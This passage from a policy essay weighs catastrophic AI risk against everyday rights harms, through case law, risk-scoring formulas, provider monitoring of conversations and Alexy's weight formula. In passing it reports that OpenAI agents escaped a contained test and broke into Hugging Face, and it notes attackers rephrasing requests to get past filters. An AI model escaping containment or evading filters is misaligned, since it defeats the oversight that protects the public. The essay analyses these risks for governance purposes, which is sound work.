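Governments can no longer plausibly claim that they weren't warned about catastrophic risk from AI. In November 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The UN's scientific panel and Türk both raised such dangers in 2026. California's law on frontier models defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, so its legislators evidently thought developers could foresee some of these dangers. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, governments can also foresee that AI agents may cause harm outside a test their developer believed was contained.

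A general warning is still less useful in court than a specific one. The officials in Tyrnauz knew which dam was broken, what would repair it and in which season the mud would come. The expert report in Istanbul identified the gas and the missing safeguard. How close the AI warnings come to this standard depends on the harm:

- **A biological attack with AI help.** The danger is fairly specific, and several developers could not rule it out in their own tests. The precautions are also known, such as testing models before release and blocking dangerous answers. General Comment 36 also requires states to take "all necessary measures" to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to private groups. This wording does not depend on the precautionary principle at all.
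- **A damaging loss of control.** Another escape from a test is foreseeable, but whether it could kill people depends on what the agents could reach. The committee wrote that states should, when necessary, have contingency plans for "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services".
- **Human extinction.** The evidence consists mainly of theory, experiments and expert opinion. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such a survey shows that informed people take the danger seriously, but it does not identify a fault that someone could repair.

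The case for a duty to regulate is therefore strong for biological attacks, reasonable for loss of control, and weak for extinction alone. Druzin and colleagues argue the weakest case, but they may not need to, because many of the same measures would reduce all three dangers. A court could require a government to have dangerous models tested and secured without deciding whether AI could end humanity.

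The law has also dealt with extreme dangers before. In an earlier comment, reproduced in the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comments and Recommendations*, the committee called nuclear weapons one of the greatest threats to the right to life without estimating the probability of nuclear war. However, everyone agreed about what nuclear weapons could do, since two of them had destroyed cities, while people still dispute what AI could do.

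Finally, a state that can foresee a danger only has to take reasonable steps against it. Russia lost the *Budayeva* case because it had done nothing, and the court gives governments wide discretion over which measures to take. A country with even a weak law on frontier models could probably defend it. The argument is strongest against a government that knows about the danger and has no rules.

### McGinnis's objection and Sunstein's reply

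The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted by Druzin and colleagues, sees "an overwhelming case" against states regulating AI for existential risk now. He argues that AI's benefits are certain and very large, while there is no consensus that the existential risk is real. He thinks regulators should discount the danger by its improbability and wait until they know more. He also thinks the precautionary principle accounts for a technology's possible harms but not for the harm of doing without it.

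The right to life also gives governments reasons both to restrict AI and to use it. If regulation delayed an AI system that found new antibiotics, people who might have lived would die. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to protect life and health.

McGinnis draws on *Laws of Fear* (2005), in which Cass Sunstein criticised the precautionary principle as paralysing. Almost every choice carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids both regulation and inaction. But Sunstein made an exception, which Druzin and colleagues cite against McGinnis. Under Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, regulators should allow a large margin of safety when people face a potentially catastrophic risk and nobody can assign it a probability. They should then choose the least costly way of reducing the risk.

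AI's existential risk seems to fit that description. McGinnis proposes to discount the danger by its improbability, but that requires an estimate of the probability. His advice to wait also assumes that regulators will learn what they need to know while they can still prevent the harm. This assumption is sensible for most products, but it fails if the first clear proof of danger is a system that nobody can switch off.

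Sunstein's principle also has a weakness, because people can imagine endless catastrophes. Someone could claim that slowing AI down might leave humanity defenceless against a future plague, and nobody could give that a probability either. The principle needs a minimum standard of evidence to exclude mere speculation, and the sea tribunal's "plausible indications" would be a reasonable choice. The evidence of catastrophic risk from AI meets that standard better now than in 2022, when McGinnis published his argument. Regulators have since gained some of the knowledge he wanted them to wait for.

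The strength of McGinnis's objection also depends on the size of the burden. The objection is strong against a long ban on developing advanced models, which would give up large benefits for an unknown gain in safety, but weak against a requirement to test whether models can help with biological weapons. Testing would cost a developer far less and preserve most of the benefits. Both the Rio Declaration and Sunstein favour the cheaper measure.

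### How such a claim would differ from a discrimination claim

The parents in the Dutch childcare scandal could each point to a demand for money, but a person who sued over a future AI catastrophe would have nothing comparable. The European Court does not always require an injury, however. In *Budayeva*, it also accepted complaints from residents who had lost no relative, because they lived in the town the mudslide hit and had been put in danger. The individual women in *KlimaSeniorinnen* could not show that they were in enough danger themselves, and most people worried about AI would have an even weaker claim. It is also an open question whether people not yet born could count as victims.

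Causation is hard to prove in both kinds of claim. Applicants have to show that a particular practice produced the disparity in a discrimination case, or that the state could have done something useful in a right-to-life case. The European Court accepts less than certainty, and in *KlimaSeniorinnen* it was enough that reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. Switzerland could not excuse itself by saying that its emissions were a tiny share of the world's, because every tonne adds to the warming.

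That reasoning does not apply well to AI. If one country prevents its companies from building a dangerous model and a company in another country releases the same model a few months later, the restriction may only have delayed its release. A government could therefore argue that its rules would not have saved anyone. This argument would be weakest for the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and strongest for countries without any leading developers.

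Applicants can try to prove discrimination by comparing thousands of past decisions, if a court lets them see the data. No one can compile statistics on a catastrophe that has never happened, so claimants would have to rely on expert witnesses and on test results, most of which companies hold. The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a similar problem after Russian courts dismissed the Tyrnauz residents' claims for compensation because the residents could not show how much of the damage was due to official negligence. The European judges objected that private individuals could not possibly prove this without an independent investigation. A court could apply that principle to AI by requiring the government to obtain a developer's test results and explain what it did about them.

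The remedies differ most. A welfare office can repay a benefit with interest. After a catastrophe, the state would owe the survivors an independent investigation and, where the evidence justified it, criminal penalties for those responsible. Druzin and colleagues hope that the prospect of prosecution would make developers more careful, but they recognise that prosecution would be pointless if no one survived, which means that a remedy for the worst cases is useful only if it comes before the harm.

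In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights declared that Switzerland had violated its duties and let it choose how to comply, under the supervision of other European governments. A similar ruling on AI could require a European state to write or strengthen its rules. No human rights court can issue a binding judgment against the United States or China, and neither country allows individuals to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee.

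## Rating severity and likelihood on one scale

Once an assessor has named the rights at stake, someone has to decide which harm to deal with first, because few organisations can deal with them all at once. Human rights due diligence ranks harms mainly by severity, while ordinary risk management multiplies severity by probability. The two methods often produce the same ranking, but the results can differ sharply when one harm is modest and almost certain and the other is enormous and very unlikely.

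### Severity before likelihood

Under Principle 24 of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies that cannot address all their effects on human rights at once should begin with the harms that would be most severe, or that delay would make impossible to repair. The commentary to Principle 14 lists three tests of severity: how grave the harm is ("scale"), how many people it affects ("scope") and whether it can be put right.

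The UN human rights office explained how to apply these tests in *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012). A harm needs to meet only one of them to count as severe. Compensation can remedy a harm only to the extent that money can restore what the person had, so it can remedy a stopped benefit payment but not a death. Delay can also make a harm harder to remedy. For example, unfairly dismissed workers may be harder to reinstate if they wait too long for a ruling and move away to find other work.

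Ordinary risk management treats probability as a main factor for any harm that has not happened yet, but under the United Nations guide, a low probability alone does not lower the priority of a severe harm. Probability can still help set the order in some cases, most obviously when two harms are equally severe.

This ranking only sets the order in which a company addresses harms, starting with the most severe, and the company must eventually address them all. Severity is also relative to the other harms that the same company has found, so a welfare office cannot put off repairing its screening program because an AI laboratory somewhere is running a graver risk. Governments and funders do have to compare harms across organisations when they allocate inspectors and money, but the principles were not written for that task.

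### Two systems, ranked two ways

The figures in this example are invented. System A scores 200,000 benefit claimants a year and wrongly flags 5 percent of them. Each flag stops the person's payments, so the system almost certainly harms 10,000 people a year. System B is an advanced model that might contribute to a disaster killing 10 million people. Experts put the yearly chance of this between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000.

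The expected value of a harm is its size multiplied by its probability. For System B, this comes to between 10 and 10,000 deaths a year. To compare that with 10,000 stopped payments, an assessor has to decide how many wrongful flags are as bad as one death.

| Wrongful flags judged as bad as one death | System A's yearly harm, in equivalent deaths | Yearly chance above which System B is worse |
|---|---|---|
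| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If the assessor counts people, as in the first row, System B never ranks above System A within the experts' range. If a death is at least a thousand times as bad as a wrongful flag, System B never ranks below System A. In between, the ranking depends on a probability that nobody knows.

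How many flags count as much as one death depends on what a flag does to people. A flag that delays one payment by a week may well be less than a thousandth as bad as a death. A flag that leaves a family tens of thousands of euros in debt, as happened to Dutch parents, is far worse. The assessor therefore needs to know as much about the welfare office's procedures as about the dangerous model. The calculation also assumes that enough small harms can be as bad as a death, which many defenders of rights reject.

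System B ranks first when severity takes priority, because its potential harm is graver (death rather than a stopped payment), affects more people (10 million rather than 10,000), and can't be reversed. The ranking is the same at both ends of the experts' range. The method's main weakness is that the ranking would stay the same even if the chance were one in a trillion.

This ranking holds only if the disaster is a real enough possibility to count. Like Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, the method therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence, such as the sea tribunal's "plausible indications".

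The ranking also depends on how far an assessor follows the consequences of the everyday harm. Among 10,000 people who suddenly lose their income, a suicide is plausible. If the assessor includes that possibility, System A also threatens lives, and the gap between the two systems narrows. System B still affects far more people, but the welfare office also has a grave and irreversible harm to prevent.

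### A formula proposed for the Council of Europe

Some assessors want a score instead of an argument. After their primer for the Council of Europe, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI*, proposed a formula that a project team could use early on, before a detailed assessment. The team gives each possible harm points for three things and adds them up:

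risk index number = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

- **Gravity** runs from 1 for a minor harm to 4 for a catastrophic one. The top level covers any loss of life, as well as irreversible injury and catastrophic damage to democracy.
- **Number of people** gets 0.5 points for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than a million.
- **Likelihood** runs from 1 for "unlikely" to 4 for "very likely".

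A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 or 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

Risk is usually calculated as a product, but Leslie and colleagues add the points because the levels are roughly logarithmic, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. For example, each band for the number of people is ten times as large as the one before and earns another half point. They also deliberately give gravity and likelihood twice the weight of the number of people.

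The two systems can score as follows, if a stopped payment counts as a "serious" harm worth 2 points.

| | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, counting all 200,000 claimants | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 7.5 | High |
| System A, counting only the 10,000 wrongly flagged | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.5 | High |
| System B, if the disaster is "unlikely" | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | High |
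| System B, if the disaster is "possible" | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Very high |

Which system scores higher depends on how the team reads the instructions. The team is told to estimate how many people the system would affect, directly or indirectly, which suggests counting all 200,000 claimants. System A then scores higher than System B if System B's harm is rated unlikely. If the team counts only the people the system wrongs, System B scores higher.

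The level "unlikely" has no figures attached and covers everything from a low risk to a highly improbable one, so it can include both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The thousandfold uncertainty that decided the ranking by expected value may therefore have no effect on this score. However, rating System B "possible" instead of "unlikely" moves it into a higher band.

The scale for the number of people has the opposite problem, because it stops too soon. A harm to exactly a million people gets 1.5 points, and a harm to any larger number gets 2, even if it affects everyone alive. If the half-point steps continued, a harm to the whole human population would get 3.5. Killing everyone therefore scores only 1.5 points more than killing one person, while the difference between "unlikely" and "very likely" is 3 points. A system that is "very likely" to kill one person scores 8.5,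 but one that is "unlikely" to cause human extinction scores 7, which is the maximum for any harm rated "unlikely".

The formula is therefore misleading as a ranking of everyday harms against catastrophes. Leslie and colleagues intended it for the more modest purpose of deciding how closely a team should examine a project, and it treats the two systems sensibly in that role. High and very high scores both call for full diligence and extensive consultation with the people affected. When a harm scores high despite being "unlikely", as System B's does, the team must also confirm with experts and affected people that its probability really is low.

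The score also leaves out whether anyone can put the harm right. That question comes up in the later, more detailed assessment, where likelihood becomes a secondary concern, in line with the UN's approach. Some answers can halt a project whatever its score, for instance if the system has no legal basis. (The proposal contains a small slip. It gives a serious, likely harm to fewer than 10,000 people as an example of high risk, but the formula gives 5.5, which is moderate.)

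### What the Council of Europe kept

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved an official method, known as HUDERIA, in February 2025 and a set of supporting resources a year later. Neither is legally binding. *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) retains the ideas of scale, scope, reversibility and probability, but the method has no formula or numerical bands. Governments or project teams choose whether to rate risks in numbers, words or both.

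This removes the ceiling at a million people and brings reversibility into the first stage of the assessment. Scope now includes how long a harm lasts as well as how many people it affects. Assessors may also consider whether a system adds to the effects of similar systems on people now or in the future. A team that follows this advice is more likely to notice accumulative risk, which is easy to miss when assessors score each system separately.

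The method is weaker on unlikely catastrophes. At the first stage, a team may end the assessment if the harms it has found are insignificant or unlikely. Read literally, this would let the developer of System B stop there, although the UN guide rules out giving a severe harm lower priority only because it is unlikely. Later, the team weighs probability and severity together to decide which harms to reduce first.

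HUDERIA also bases the level of probability on the amount and quality of the evidence that a harm is likely. This works well for System A, which has thousands of past decisions to study. For a new danger, it mixes up probability with strength of evidence, so a team could underrate the danger merely because nobody has studied it.

### Counting a model's failures

Assessors can often count failures for everyday harms, which is better than rating the risk in words. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, three researchers connected with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how to do this for AI models. They assess likelihood by the rate of bad outputs, scale by a rating of how bad those outputs are, and scope by which groups the outputs affect. They judge remediability afterwards, because it depends on the organisation that uses the model.

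The researchers tested the method on political news. In a presidential debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers asked five models, all since superseded, to write headlines for 14 news articles about the claim, wording the request in 12 different ways. They chose headlines because many readers read nothing else.

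The first right at stake was access to information. Across all models, 53.3 percent of headlines made it explicit that the claim was false, 28.2 percent implied it, and 18.5 percent did neither. Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed to correct the claim least often, in 13.8 percent of its headlines, and LLaMA 4 Maverick most often, in 24.8 percent.

However, 72.8 percent of Claude's uncorrected headlines mentioned Haitians, the highest share of any model. The researchers concluded that Claude reduced the likelihood of harm but increased its scope. But only about 10 percent of all Claude's headlines both left the claim uncorrected and mentioned Haitians (72.8 percent of 13.8 percent). The lowest share for any model was 51.9 percent, so the equivalent figure for LLaMA must have been at least 13 percent. Claude therefore appears to have posed less risk than LLaMA to Haitian residents of Springfield, in both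 likelihood and scope.

For the second right, freedom of thought, the researchers measured whether the models' headlines were more partisan than the originals. They found a significant increase in only 3.0 percent of cases and a reversal of the political slant in 0.2 percent. All the models mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did.

The researchers then turned the figures into ratings. For access to information, they rated scale as medium, scope as high and likelihood as medium. For freedom of thought, they rated scale as high, scope as medium and likelihood as high. No fixed rule links the percentages to these ratings, and it is hard to see why a failure rate of 18.5 percent is "medium" when the much rarer shifts in partisanship contribute to a "high". The researchers acknowledge that such judgements depend on context and may not transfer to medicine or law. They also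 chose not to combine the ratings into a single score, which at least lets others dispute each one separately.

Testers can estimate how often a model writes bad headlines by counting them, because it can write thousands and some will be bad. Counting would not work for System B. If testers run n independent trials and see no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Even then, testers would know only how often the model gives dangerous help, and the chance of a disaster also depends on whether anyone wants that help and can act on it.

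### Rights and catastrophe in one guide

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to cover both kinds of harm in one guide. The first version appeared in 2022, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was writing its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Barrett and colleagues proposed additions on human rights and catastrophic risk. They argued that the two are connected, because harms to individuals can accumulate into a catastrophe and catastrophes tend to hurt disadvantaged people most.

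They adapted the agency's existing scale for rating the impact of threats to information systems. A "moderate" impact can include significant but non-life-threatening harm to people. A "high" impact can include deaths or life-threatening injuries, and a "very high" impact has several severe or catastrophic effects. System A would probably be moderate and System B very high. This scale also doesn't distinguish between several severe effects and the end of humanity.

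Barrett and colleagues added a list of factors that could make the consequences for society severe or catastrophic. One is that a model has many dangerous uses its developer did not intend. Another is that the same bias affects a large part of the population. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects a million applicants could therefore receive a high rating, though it would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

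Like the original, the scale rates harm to an organisation alongside harm to people, so a major financial loss for the company can get the same "high" rating as someone's death. This is a serious flaw from a human rights perspective. The United Nations guide separates the two kinds of harm by defining human rights risks as the risks that a company's operations pose to people.

The most useful advice from Barrett and colleagues is to keep a scenario in the assessment even if its probability or size is unknown, especially if the result could be catastrophic. Assessors should record the scenario, review it at least once a year, and list in advance the events that would require a new assessment, such as a safeguard failing or a much more powerful AI system arriving earlier than expected. An outsider can check whether a company has done these things, even if nobody can check its estimate of the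 probability.

The work led to a longer guide for general-purpose models, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes version 1.1 as the first annual update. In February 2026 the same Berkeley centre published a separate 67-page guide for AI agents because it considered methods designed around models inadequate for systems that act on their own, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

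### When nobody can defend a probability

An assessor who cannot justify a single figure can use a range, a scenario or a separate scale. The best choice depends on how much people know about the danger.

A range is suitable when some evidence supports each end. The assessor should carry the whole range through the calculation, because reducing it to a single number hides the choice of midpoint. For System B, the ordinary average of the two ends is about 1 in 2,000, which gives roughly 5,000 expected deaths a year. The midpoint in terms of ratios is about 1 in 32,000, which gives roughly 320. If ten wrongful flags are as bad as one death, System B ranks above System A using the ordinary average and below it using the ratio midpoint.

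Often the decision is the same across the whole range, so nobody has to settle the probability first. Suppose that a safeguard would halve System B's risk and cost $50 million a year. At the low end of the range, it would prevent five expected deaths a year, at $10 million each. At the high end, it would prevent 5,000, at $10,000 each. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules. By that standard, the safeguard is worth its cost even at 1 in 1,000,000.

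The same reasoning applies to System A. If having caseworkers check each case before stopping payments would cheaply prevent most of the mistakes, the welfare office should introduce that check, wherever the system ranks. The best use of the next dollar depends on how much harm each available measure would prevent, which a ranking of harms does not show.

Experts who cannot defend even a range may still understand how the harm would happen. An assessor can then write a scenario and examine each step. For an AI-assisted biological attack, someone has to want to carry it out, get useful help from a model, obtain the materials, make the pathogen and release it. Testers can study the help the model gives, and regulators can check how easy the materials are to buy. This produces a list of weak points and safeguards, but no overall estimate.

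Scenarios can mislead because people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes the story less probable. Scenarios also leave out whatever assessors fail to imagine. Assessors can reduce both problems by writing several scenarios that lead to the same harm in different ways and prioritizing safeguards that would help in most of them.

For human extinction, experts disagree about how it would happen as well as how likely it is, so a separate scale makes more sense. A regulator could rate everyday harms by how often they occur and how badly they hurt people, and rate possible catastrophes by their severity, their reversibility and the strength of the evidence. Each scale would use information that assessors can get. Separating them would also prevent catastrophes from being ranked last for lack of statistics, and prevent a harm such as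 a wrongly stopped payment from looking trivial beside ten million deaths.

Even with separate scales, officials still have to compare the two kinds of harm when they divide a budget between the lists. Any division implies a view about how probable a catastrophe is and how much a wrongful flag matters. The officials should publish their decision and their reasons so that benefit claimants and biosecurity researchers can both challenge it.

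## Deciding when protection against catastrophe costs people their rights today

Officials can divide a budget between everyday and catastrophic harms, but some precautions against catastrophe directly limit the rights of people alive today. For example, AI providers use software to scan users' conversations for anyone seeking help with a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. All users lose some privacy, though almost all of them are innocent.

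### What providers scan now

By June 2025, OpenAI was monitoring for dangerous biology in every product that used its frontier models, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). If an exchange looks unsafe, filters block the answer, and automated systems and sometimes people review the exchange. The company may then suspend the account, investigate the user and, in "egregious cases", tell the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar system for violence in general. Software analyses users' content and behaviour, and trained staff read flagged conversations in context. Users can appeal against a ban. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

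Some business customers had an arrangement under which Anthropic kept none of their data. Since 9 June 2026, this arrangement has not been available for Anthropic's most capable models, and the company keeps these customers' prompts and the models' answers for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log that they cannot alter records each time they do. Customers who want no storage can stay with older models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

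Anthropic's help page *How long do you store my data* stated in October 2025 that the company kept flagged conversations for up to two years and scores from its safety software for up to seven years. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* quotes a clause that lets the company use flagged conversations to improve its models even if the user has opted out.

Providers can report users to the police too readily or not readily enough. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a Canadian user, and the company banned the account without telling the police. Eight months later, the police alleged, the 18-year-old user killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) explained in a letter to a Canadian minister that the company had not identified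 credible and imminent planning. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would now report the same account.

Looser criteria will also catch more people who mean no harm. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two reports that Anthropic made to the police about six weeks apart. In August a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that the company's chief executive was his target. He later said he had been joking, and by early September nobody had charged him. Then a woman in Florida wrote that she would shoot up a sheriff's office. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary, and she now faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Brinsa objects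 that Anthropic has not published who decides whether to report a user, how fast, or against what threshold, though he does not argue that it should have kept quiet. Without those details, an outsider can hardly judge whether the intrusion is proportionate.

These cases involved guns. People who want to make a pathogen are much rarer, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose that 100 million people use a model and 10 of them are planning a biological attack. A scanner that caught 9 of the 10 and wrongly flagged one innocent user in 10,000 would flag about 10,000 innocent people, or more than 1,100 for each plotter it caught.

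Human rights treaties do not cover a company that scans on its own initiative, but the legal test applies in full once a legislature orders the scanning. A law requiring every provider of a frontier model to scan for help with mass-casualty weapons would therefore be subject to that test.

### Alexy's weight formula

A court would test this law for proportionality, and the hardest part would be weighing privacy against life. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought there were no rational standards for such weighing, so judges did it arbitrarily or out of habit. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy disagrees. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), he argues that the more a measure damages one right, the more important it must be to satisfy the other, and that judges can give reasons for how they assess both the damage and the importance.

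He takes his examples from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Health warnings on cigarettes were an easy case, since they burden tobacco firms lightly and the danger to health is great. A harder case involved the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks in damages, which the Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with free expression. It held that "cripple" could justify damages because it humiliated him, but that "born Murderer" could not, because it belonged to a series of jokes about people's surnames at birth and did him moderate harm at most.

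Alexy illustrates this reasoning with a formula:

W = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the right the measure restricts (here, privacy), and the bottom line describes the right it protects (here, life). If W is above 1, the restricted right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If W is below 1, the measure may stand.

- **Intensity (I)** is how badly the measure damages the first right, or how badly the second would suffer without the measure. A light effect counts as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4.
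- **Abstract weight (W₁ and W₂)** is how important each right is apart from the facts of the case, on the same scale. Life, for example, weighs more than a general freedom to do as one likes. Equal weights cancel out.
- **Reliability (R)** is how good the evidence is. It is 1 if the claim is certain, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false.

In its cannabis judgment, the court upheld the ban although it found the legislature's evidence only plausible. The denominator in Alexy's formula, which represents the case for the ban, was therefore at most 2, the highest score for importance (4) multiplied by the score for plausible evidence (1/2). Alexy infers that the judges cannot have regarded the loss of liberty as serious, because a serious loss would have scored 4, and a result of 4/2, being greater than 1, would have defeated the ban.

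The table applies the formula to the scanning law, assuming equal abstract weights and a serious threat to life. The privacy loss is certain because the law orders it.

| Evidence for the threat | Light privacy loss | Moderate privacy loss | Serious privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Plausible | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Not evidently false | 1 | 2 | 4 |

When a serious loss of privacy is weighed against a threat with barely any evidence behind it, the result is (4 × 1) / (4 × 1/4), or 4, so privacy clearly outweighs the threat. If the loss is light, the result is 1, and the two are balanced.

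The cell that applies to real scanning depends on what happens to the conversation. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about bulk interception of communications, the European Court of Human Rights held that the intrusion grows as the process moves from automatic collection to examination by an analyst. A filter that checks a message and keeps nothing is probably a light intrusion. Storing the message for 30 days is arguably a moderate intrusion, and a stranger reading someone's diary is a serious one.

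For biological attacks, the developers' own tests make the danger plausible. But reliability also has to cover whether scanning would help prevent it. In the cannabis case, the doubt was whether the ban was needed to avoid the danger. Scanning raises a similar doubt, because a determined attacker can download a model and run it without a provider watching. If the benefit is also plausible, automatic filtering passes with 1/2, storage ties, and routine human reading of everyone's conversations fails with 2. Reading only flagged conversations is easier to defend because there is some evidence about the particular user.

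In a tie, the legislature may choose whether to order storage. Alexy (2014), in *Principios formales*, bases this freedom partly on the democratic principle that elected legislators should make as many of society's important decisions as possible. Bublitz and Winter's rule in Verfassungsblog, under which courts would break ties in favour of humanity's long-term interests, seems to remove the freedom to decline. However, they want courts to use it only when no other rule settles the case. Deference to the legislature is one of those other rules, so courts might never reach theirs.

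### One death and a billion deaths

The highest intensity on Alexy's scale is 4, for "serious", so one killing and a billion killings both score 4. With equally good evidence, a scanning law that could save one person would therefore do as well in court as one that could save a billion.

Alexy offers a finer scale that might help. It divides each of the three grades into three, making nine, with values that double at each step from 1 to 256. But this scale still can't distinguish much among the worst harms. If one death gets the top value of 256, a billion deaths can get no more. If one death ranks a step lower, at 128, a billion deaths count for only twice as much.

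The finer scale also changes results that didn't depend on the number of people affected. On the original scale, a top-grade threat with hardly any evidence counted as 1, and a moderate loss of privacy outweighed it. The same threat now counts as 256 × 1/4, or 64, and only a privacy loss in one of the top two grades outweighs it. Alexy also allows for a finer reliability scale, and if that scale ran down to 1/256, the threat would count as 1 again. The outcome would then depend on how many steps somebody had chosen for each scale.

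Another repair is to give life a higher abstract weight than privacy, say 4 against 2. A threat to life with little evidence behind it then outweighs a light privacy loss, because (1 × 2 × 1) / (4 × 4 × 1/4) is 1/2. This is a reasonable view of the two rights. García-Yzaguirre's *Abstract Weight Revisited* treats abstract weight as a priority between principles that other reasons can defeat and that does not depend on how intense the interference is in the case. Abstract weight can't distinguish one death from a billion either, because both involve the same right to life.

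The most direct fix is to multiply intensity by the number of people affected. A billion deaths then count as 4 billion, but the users' losses must be multiplied too. If a billion people each suffer a light loss of privacy, their losses total 1 billion. A threat to ten million lives, discounted because there is barely any evidence for it, comes to 10 million, so privacy outweighs it by 100 to 1. This is absurd, because Alexy's grades were meant to rank harms, and multiplying treats them as exact ratios, which makes scanning four users as bad as one death.

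More realistic values would fix that but expose another fault. If reliability can never drop below 1/4, anyone could override any right by imagining a large enough disaster. If reliability can drop as far as the evidence warrants, the formula becomes an expected-value calculation, and an assessor again needs a probability that nobody knows.

The legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis objects in *Total Freedom* that balancing has the same defect as utilitarianism, which never found a common measure for everything it compares. He quotes Alexy's reply that his formula is "a structure of legal and moral argumentation", not an alternative to moral argument. The reply is fair, but it means that judges must decide whether numbers count before they use the formula.

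### Whether imposing a small risk violates a right

A company that releases a capable AI model exposes everyone to a slight risk of being killed by someone using it. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how a theory of rights should treat such risks. If imposing any risk of death violates a right, nobody may drive a car or fly a plane over a town, and the company may not release its model. It also may not scan conversations, because each scan carries a slight risk of a wrongful arrest. But if imposing a risk never violates a right, a company that risks a billion lives wrongs nobody unless the harm occurs.

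Bajgar and Horenovsky avoid both extremes by setting a small probability of violation that society will tolerate. A fixed number is easy to apply but doesn't reflect who benefits from the risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that people may impose a risk on someone if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits that person. Drivers, for instance, endanger each other, but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel.

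AI fits this account less well than driving does. A subscriber gets something in return for the danger, but a farmer with no internet connection gains little and could die in the same epidemic. Her complaint is strongest when the company could have removed the risk cheaply. On Hansson's account, providers and their customers seem to owe scanning to people like her. Fairness matters among the customers too. If a virologist's ordinary work keeps setting off the filters, she bears far more of the burden than other users, and the provider should offer her a way to show that she is a legitimate researcher.

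### Whether many small losses can outweigh a grave one

Suppose we knew for certain that scanning a billion people's conversations would save exactly one life. Someone who adds up all losses must accept that some number of scanned conversations would be as bad as a death. Many philosophers reject this kind of addition.

The most radical is John Taurek. As Chapman recounts, Taurek argued that someone who can save either one person or five from the same fate should flip a coin to give each person an equal chance, because no one suffers all five losses. This view implies that a billion small intrusions never add up to a large one, but also that a billion deaths are no worse than one. Alexy's capped scale gives the same result, and anyone who accepted it would seem to have no special reason to worry about catastrophes.

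T. M. Scanlon takes a less extreme position in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines a technician, Jones, who is trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has as strong a complaint as Jones. Likewise, no user who loses a little privacy has as strong a complaint as someone who would otherwise die. Scanlon lets numbers count when the individual claims are equally serious, so he can prefer saving a billion people to saving one.

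If a conversation flagged under a scanning law reaches a government that tortures its critics, his method implies that the user may have a claim as grave as a murder victim's. The conditions for sharing data therefore matter more than the scanning. OpenAI (2026) tells governments that it will disclose user data only through valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms, or if it believes in good faith that an emergency poses a danger of death or serious injury.

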